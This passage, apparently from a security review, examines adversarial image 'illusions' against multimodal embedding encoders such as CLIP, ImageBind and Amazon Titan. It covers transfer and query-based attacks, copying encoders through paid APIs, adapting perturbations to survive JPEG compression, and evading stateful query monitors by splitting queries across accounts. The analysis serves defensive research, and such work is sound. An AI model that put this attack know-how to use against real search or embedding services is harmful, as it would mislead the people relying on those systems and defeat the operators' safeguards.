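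There is a theoretical reason to expect this. CLIP's training loss depends only on the cosines between images and texts, so rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change it. Sharut Gupta and colleagues prove that if two models give the same cosines for a sufficiently varied set of examples, a single rotation or reflection maps one model's image and text embeddings onto the other's. They also show that ideal models trained on different datasets would give scores that differ only by a constant, if each dataset's creators selected images and texts independently of each other. LAION-400M doesn't meet this condition, and its CLIP-based filtering could itself have made the new model's embedding space resemble CLIP's.

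If the relationship also held for altered images, illusions would transfer perfectly, because E₂(x + δ) would equal Q · E₁(x + δ) and every cosine with a text would be the same in both models. But the main experiments fit and test the map on ordinary images, so they don't show whether it holds for altered ones. The linear map in the Gemini and Cohere experiments has the same limitation. A cosine of 0.9 also leaves a substantial mismatch, since the component of one embedding perpendicular to the other is 0.44 times its length.

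### Ancestry, training data or convergence

Attacks made on CLIP sometimes work on proprietary models, and there are three main possible explanations. The models may descend from CLIP, they may have learned from much of the same data, or large encoders in general may converge on similar representations. Zhang and colleagues considered CLIP ancestry and a more general form of transfer when they discussed Titan, but a direct rate of 3% needs little explanation, so the chat models are a better test.

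Among open encoders, shared ancestry is the explanation with the clearest support, and it accounts for nearly all the highest transfer rates. But attacks can also transfer without it. O-Attack succeeded 95.5% of the time on LLaVA v1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder, and 90.4% on InternVL 3.5, whose encoder comes from outside the CLIP family. Input attacks also transferred between Isha Gupta and colleagues' ResNets, which had no common pretrained ancestor. Shared ancestry doesn't guarantee transfer either, as the fully trained AudioCLIP shows.

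Shared training data would explain the ResNet result, since all ten classifiers learned from the same images. The X-Transfer patterns that resembled satellite imagery also support this explanation. The encoders that X-Transfer picked most often came from several different web datasets, so Huang and colleagues suggested that variety in training data helps transfer. But OpenAI trained CLIP's ViT and convolutional encoders on the same 400 million image-text pairs, and a basic untargeted attack on one fooled the other only 13% to 17% of the time. Common data may give the encoders' gradients a shared component that is too small for a weak attack to exploit.

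The convergence explanation draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that models trained at sufficient scale approach a common representation reflecting the structure of the world. Jha and colleagues supported this idea in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by translating text embeddings from one model's space to another's without matched pairs. If convergence extends to how encoders respond to altered pixels, attacks should transfer between large encoders, even unrelated ones.

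Later work supports some of this and qualifies the rest. Sharut Gupta and colleagues fitted an explicit map between two spaces because, they point out, similar patterns of similarity don't provide one by themselves. Isha Gupta and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs and ignores rotations. Some independently developed language models scored as high as 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, yet the inserted vectors mostly failed to transfer between them. Isha Gupta and colleagues also consider whether further convergence could make even representation attacks transferable.

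Nie and colleagues used CKA to compare two CLIP surrogates with LLaVA v1.6 and InternVL 3.5. Similarity was not always highest at the final layer, which is part of why O-Attack uses several late layers. The results fit the idea of broadly shared features, but the comparison again used ordinary photos. Convergence alone can't explain why altered pages never transferred between document embedders, though that experiment's set-up may have hidden some similarity.

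The evidence best fits a combination of shared ancestry and similar training data. When the attacker's surrogate model is closely related to the target, it provides most of the target's gradient. Different encoders trained on similar web data share a smaller component, which the best attacks exploit. A general tendency for encoders to converge on similar representations might enlarge that component, but this effect is hard to distinguish from that of shared data while nearly all large encoders are trained on the web.

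### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate them by training pairs of encoders with the same architecture and similar accuracy, then testing the same strong attack on each pair. The explanations predict different results:

| Pair of encoders | Ancestry | Shared data | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same pretrained starting weights | High | High | High |
| Same data, separate random starting weights | Low | High | High |
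| No data in common, separate random starting weights | Low | Low | High |

The third pair would need datasets that don't overlap and weren't filtered with the same CLIP model. Repeating the test at several model sizes would help, because convergence predicts that transfer in the third row will improve as the models grow. Researchers should also record gradient cosines and the target text's rank to detect partial transfer.

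Nobody outside Amazon can retrain Titan, but an attacker could run a narrower test by making illusions separately on CLIP, SigLIP and an encoder from outside both families, then comparing how many from each transfer directly to Titan. If Titan descends from one family, illusions from that family should transfer clearly more often. Similar rates across all three would suggest shared data or convergence, provided they were well above the rate for unaltered images. About 200 images per family would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 3% and 10%.

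## What the success rates mean for an attacker without the weights

An attacker's chance of fooling a particular service depends mainly on whether they can get an encoder closely related to the one it uses and on what the service returns for each query. The table gives the closest available evidence for four situations, with success rates per image.

| What the attacker has | Closest evidence | Success | Strength of evidence |
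|---|---|---|---|
| A close relative of the encoder | Illusions between related open encoders | 88–100% | Strong for near-copies, weak after heavy fine-tuning |
| No known relative, but an API that returns vectors | Search on Titan, with and without surrogates | 30–42% | Moderate: one commercial encoder, 50 images per attack |
| Only labels or search results | Label-only attack on an ImageNet classifier | 50% within 12 queries | Weak: not an embedding service |
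| No queries at all | Direct transfer to Titan and to image search engines | 3% on Titan, 53–84% on search engines | Weak: different attacks and measures |

### Estimates by level of access

An attacker who has a model closely related to the target can do almost as well as one who has the target's weights. The main obstacle is fine-tuning, which stopped illusions from working on the finished AudioCLIP model.

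Guessing the lineage may not be hard. Companies sometimes name their encoder in documentation or code, and Raelijohn and colleagues show that search results can reveal it. In their test of 13 open text embedding models, any one of eleven nonsense strings was enough to distinguish the right model from the other twelve when the system returned three documents. Hiding results with a cosine similarity below 0.5 made the strings useless, but 580 of 7,433 ordinary questions still identified the model. The threshold also cut one model's recall from 54% to 15%. The method requires the attacker to have the documents and a list of candidates that includes the right model, and a company's private fine-tuned version wouldn't be on that list.

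If the attacker doesn't know the encoder's lineage but the service returns vectors, the Titan experiment applies directly. Each success there cost a few dollars. The same kind of search worked on 98% to 100% of images on the open encoders, so rates on other commercial encoders could be well above 42%.

An attacker learns much less from labels or search results than from embedding vectors. If the attacker sees only the winning label, a change that brings the image closer to its target without changing the label tells them nothing. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports that starting a label-only search from a transferred perturbation, made with its universal attack UnivIntruder, reduced the average number of queries on a ResNet-50 classifier from 10,522 to 2,350. Half the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700.

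That classifier chose from a fixed list of labels. An attacker who plants an image in a search index may have to wait for the service to process it, and gets no feedback until the image appears in the visible results. The 12-query figure is therefore probably too optimistic for search.

Attacks that use no queries have succeeded on anywhere from almost no images to most of them. Part of the difference may come from the attack, since the one that succeeded 3% of the time on Titan was basic. UnivIntruder applies random changes of scale, rotation and position while it optimises the perturbation. It succeeded on 63% to 85% of images against four ImageNet classifiers with these changes, and on 0.4% to 12% without them.

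UnivIntruder also fooled image search services without querying them first. With "hen" as the target and 100 altered photos per service, it succeeded 53% of the time on Google, 68% on Taobao, 79% on JD and 84% on Baidu. These figures count an attack as successful even if the results only resemble a hen or belong to a similar category. Under a stricter definition, the success rate still exceeded 40% on all four services. But hens may be an easy target. The altered photo was also the search query, so it didn't have to outrank genuine photos of hens.

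An attacker without queries can also avoid perturbations altogether by planting pages that simply look relevant, as in the document-retrieval experiments.

### Trying again

Many attackers don't need a particular image to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts succeed independently, an attacker using the hybrid attack, which has a 42% success rate, has a 93% chance (1 − 0.58⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. With direct transfer, which has a 3% success rate, the chance is 14% in five attempts and 78% in fifty.

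An attacker who can check the results could make fifty illusions on OpenCLIP, buy one Titan embedding for each, and use only those that hit the target. The embeddings would cost a third of a cent in total. The hybrid attack averaged 18,019 queries per image, so an attacker who doesn't care which image they use may do better with many transferred illusions than with a long search. An attacker who can't check the results would have to publish all fifty, and the operator could notice any of them.

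The success rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for direct transfer is about 1% to 8%, so the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts ranges from 40% to 99%. For five attempts with the hybrid attack, the corresponding range is 82% to 98%.

These calculations also assume that attempts are independent, which may not hold. Attempts against one service share an encoder and usually a target text, and some targets may be much harder than others. Suppose illusions transfer 30% of the time for one target in ten and never for the rest. The average is still 3%, but fifty attempts at a randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. A 42% average could likewise come from a 70% rate on 60% of targets and zero on the others. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would then be about 60% instead of 93%.

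Zhang and colleagues paired each image with its own random target, so their averages don't separate difficult images from difficult targets. Changing the image helps only if the image was the difficulty. Repeating an attack on the same image with a new random seed probably helps least, since the image, target and encoder all stay the same. To measure how much repetition helps, researchers would need to try many images against each of several fixed targets.

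### From a fooled encoder to a useful result

Fooling the encoder may not be enough to fool the system that uses its output. For example, the early-stopped illusions on ImageBind changed the label but not the image that a generator produced.

More alignment usually helps. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) made illusions on ImageBind and tested them at several levels of alignment. The table gives their results for 100 images with the standard objective, which maximises only the cosine similarity with the target text.

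| Alignment with target | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 22% | 38% | 44% | 48% | 45% |
| Image generation | 24% | 57% | 69% | 80% | 81% |
| Retrieving an image of the target | 14% | 43% | 44% | 50% | 62% |

For captioning and generation, an attack succeeded if the target was among the ten best-matching labels out of 1,000, while retrieval required the top result to show the target. Captioning success fell by three images in 100 between alignments of 0.6 and 0.7, which could easily be chance. Sawai and Zhou saw a similar pattern on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP with 350 images. Some of the decline at high alignments may come from their scoring, which counts an image as a failure if it never reaches the required alignment. That can't explain the drop on ImageBind, where every image reached 0.7.

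They suspected that position relative to the modality gap also matters. Their attack, GapAttack, adds a second term to the objective:

maximise cos(u, v) + λ · (v − u) · g

Here u is the illusion's embedding, v is the embedding of the target text, and g is a vector of length 1 pointing from the average image embedding to the average text embedding. With a positive λ, the second term rewards illusions that stay on the image side of the gap. On the CLIP model, adding this term raised captioning success from 44% to 57% with one captioner and from 56% to 65% with another. Zero-shot classification succeeded every time with or without it.

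Illusions on the text side may do worse partly because most captioners learn from image embeddings and handle text-like ones poorly. This can't be the whole explanation, because a captioner trained on text embeddings also did worse with them, at 57% compared with 72% for illusions on the image side.

GapAttack assumes white-box access and uses a perturbation bound of 32/255, twice the usual one, so its success rates don't apply to an attacker without the weights. The idea might still be useful to such an attacker. They could estimate g using only the embeddings of ordinary images and texts, which an embedding service sells, and then add the second term to the score in a query-based search. Sawai and Zhou didn't test this.

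Attackers' 42% success rate on Titan is for changing a label. The rate for controlling a caption or generated picture could be much lower, particularly because these searches stopped once the label changed.

### Copying the encoder

An attacker can use the vectors a service returns to train a copy of its embedding model. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied text embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. They collected embeddings for up to 8.7 million search queries and passages, then trained public language models from the BERT family to minimise the cosine distance to those embeddings. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the total stayed under $300.

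The larger copies kept about 89% of the originals' average ranking score on a varied set of search tasks. When the copy of Cohere's model embedded the queries and the original embedded the passages, the pair kept 98% of the original's score, so the two models could largely share one vector space. Tamber and colleagues mention that a stolen model could be used to write passages that rank artificially high. Their work covers only text, but an attacker making illusions needs gradients with respect to pixels.

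Researchers have also copied image encoders. *StolenEncoder* (2022) is an early example, and *Can't Steal?* (2022) presents a method called Cont-Steal. The method alters each image in two different ways, then sends one version to the original encoder and the other to the copy. Training pulls the copy's embedding towards the original's embedding of the same image and away from those of other images. In tests that copied CLIP's image encoder, classifiers built on the copy and on the original agreed on 89% to 91% of small CIFAR-10 images when the copy was trained on other small photos, but on only 60% when it was trained on pictures of clothing.

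*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) extends the approach to encoders for graphs (networks of linked items) and argues that it should work on any encoder matched to a public text encoder. An attacker making illusions may not even need a public text encoder, since they can buy the embedding of the target text and copy only the image encoder.

However, agreement on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that attacks transfer. *Can't Steal?* tests this in its appendix with untargeted attacks on a small image encoder. Accuracy was about 73% on unaltered images. Adversarial images made on the copy with projected gradient descent reduced it to 20.3%, but those made on an unrelated classifier, trained on house numbers, reduced it to 24.6%. Using the copy therefore lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points more than using the unrelated classifier.

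There seems to be no published test of cross-modal illusions made on a copied encoder. The copy might respond to small pixel changes differently from the original, but an attacker could try to fix this by including altered images in the training data. At Titan's price, a million embeddings would cost $60. A test would usefully complement the Titan experiment, because an attacker with a good copy could reuse it for every later illusion instead of paying for an expensive search each time.

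### Filters the attacker can't see

A service may process images before encoding them, which can destroy a perturbation. JPEG compression stopped most white-box illusions until Zhang and colleagues adapted the illusions to compression.

Adapting an illusion to survive JPEG compression makes it less effective if the service doesn't compress images. On ImageBind, adapted illusions succeeded 88% of the time with compression but 72% without it, and adaptation lowered the average alignment without compression from 0.77 to 0.36. A standard illusion succeeds 100% of the time without compression and 5% with it. If q is the probability that the service compresses images, a standard illusion therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95q and an adapted one with probability 0.72 + 0.16q. The adapted version is better if q is above about 25%. On AudioCLIP, where adaptation lowers the success rate without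 compression by only two percentage points, the threshold is about 3%. Adapting is therefore usually the better choice for an attacker who doesn't know the pipeline.

All these JPEG tests used white-box illusions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test compression against their transfer or query attacks, but later work on chat models found that compression barely affected a stronger transfer attack. A query-based attack should adapt to any fixed filter inside the service, even if the attacker doesn't know about it, because the returned vectors already reflect the filter. A filter outside the service is a bigger problem for an attacker who perfects an illusion on Titan directly, because a shop may compress or resize the uploaded photo before sending it to Titan.

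Generative purification looks stronger, but the evidence has similar gaps. Akbarian and colleagues tested white-box illusions on ImageBind and found that purification and plain JPEG compression both cut the share of generated pictures showing the target from 62% to zero. But a classifier recognised the original content in 43% of the pictures generated after purification, compared with 25% after JPEG.

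They also tried to attack through the purifier. After 3,000 steps, most illusions had a cosine below 0.19 with their targets, whereas successful attacks without the defence averaged 0.52. They explain that the purifier disrupts the gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a natural next test, but they report no query-based or transfer attack. A supplement by Akbarian and colleagues reports that the purifier adds 2.3% to the computation of a pipeline that includes an image generator. The percentage would be higher for a service that only returns embeddings.

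DiffPure is a purification defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports that it cut the success of UnivIntruder, a transfer attack, on an ImageNet classifier from 79% to 19%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 71% to 65%. Another defence cut the attack's success to 0.6% but more than halved accuracy on unaltered images. The attack wasn't adapted to either defence, and the targets weren't embedding models.

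A provider could also blur, crop or compress an image and check whether its embedding changes unusually much. On ImageBind, the average cosine between an image and its transformed versions was 0.88 for unaltered images, 0.37 for standard illusions and 0.78 for illusions adapted to JPEG. The adapted illusions are thus much harder to distinguish from real images. The scores of UnivIntruder's perturbed images also largely overlapped with those of ordinary images in this kind of test. The check may catch basic illusions but miss those most likely to transfer.

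### What query monitoring could catch

Query-based attacks leave an obvious trace because the attacker sends thousands of nearly identical images. Blacklight, a monitor that compares fragments of each query with those of earlier ones, has reduced the success rates of some attacks to as low as zero, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

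Legitimate users can also submit similar images, such as frames from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that comparing queries one by one causes false alarms, and that attackers can adjust the size and direction of their changes to stay below the similarity threshold.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses both problems by adding a second stage. The monitor first groups similar images using random fragments that the attacker can't predict. It then looks for patterns over time in the classifier's probabilities, because each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, while camera frames don't. The monitor detected up to 100% of attacks, including Square Attack, the method Zhang and colleagues adapted for Titan, and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences.

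Even so, most of its alarms could be false in practice. If one sequence in a thousand came from an attacker, a 6% false positive rate would produce about 60 false alarms for every real attack. The second stage relies on class probabilities, which an embedding service doesn't produce. A provider might look for similar patterns in the embeddings, but Lee and colleagues tested only classifiers. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts, so a monitor that checks each account separately may miss them.

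Monitoring would probably work best against the long searches used on Titan, which averaged about 18,000 to 21,000 queries per image. It would work less well against an attacker who needs only a dozen queries, or who checks fifty different transferred illusions once each. An attacker who copies an encoder using ordinary, varied photos also wouldn't produce the groups of similar images that monitoring could detect. A pure transfer attack leaves nothing for monitoring to detect, which is one reason Huang and colleagues consider such attacks stealthier and more practical.

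### What a provider can conclude

Keeping the weights secret helps only if attackers lack a good substitute. If a model is derived from a public one and has changed little, attackers can use the public version instead. Hiding the model's name adds little protection if they can identify it from its behaviour. Secrecy protects an independently trained encoder more, although the Titan results show that selling the encoder's vectors removes some of that protection.

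A provider can measure its own exposure more easily than an outsider can, because it knows which public model it started from. It can make a few hundred illusions on that model and count how many work on the finished encoder. It should use a strong transfer attack with random transformations, since a basic one could make the encoder look safer than it is. The test should also cover the whole pipeline, including any compression, and record search rankings as well as labels.

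Unlike sellers of embeddings, companies that run a search service can keep vectors and similarity scores private. This makes it harder to copy the model or to search for an illusion through queries. Adding noise to the vectors is less promising, because in the Cont-Steal experiments, noise that cut the copy's accuracy from 73% to 41% also cut the original's from 73% to 10%.

Retraining the encoder on adversarial images would address the weakness itself. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, this training kept UnivIntruder's success rate to roughly 15% to 30%, compared with over 90% on ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues expect adversarial training to make multimodal embeddings considerably less accurate, so a provider would have to weigh that loss against the risk for every customer who uses the encoder.
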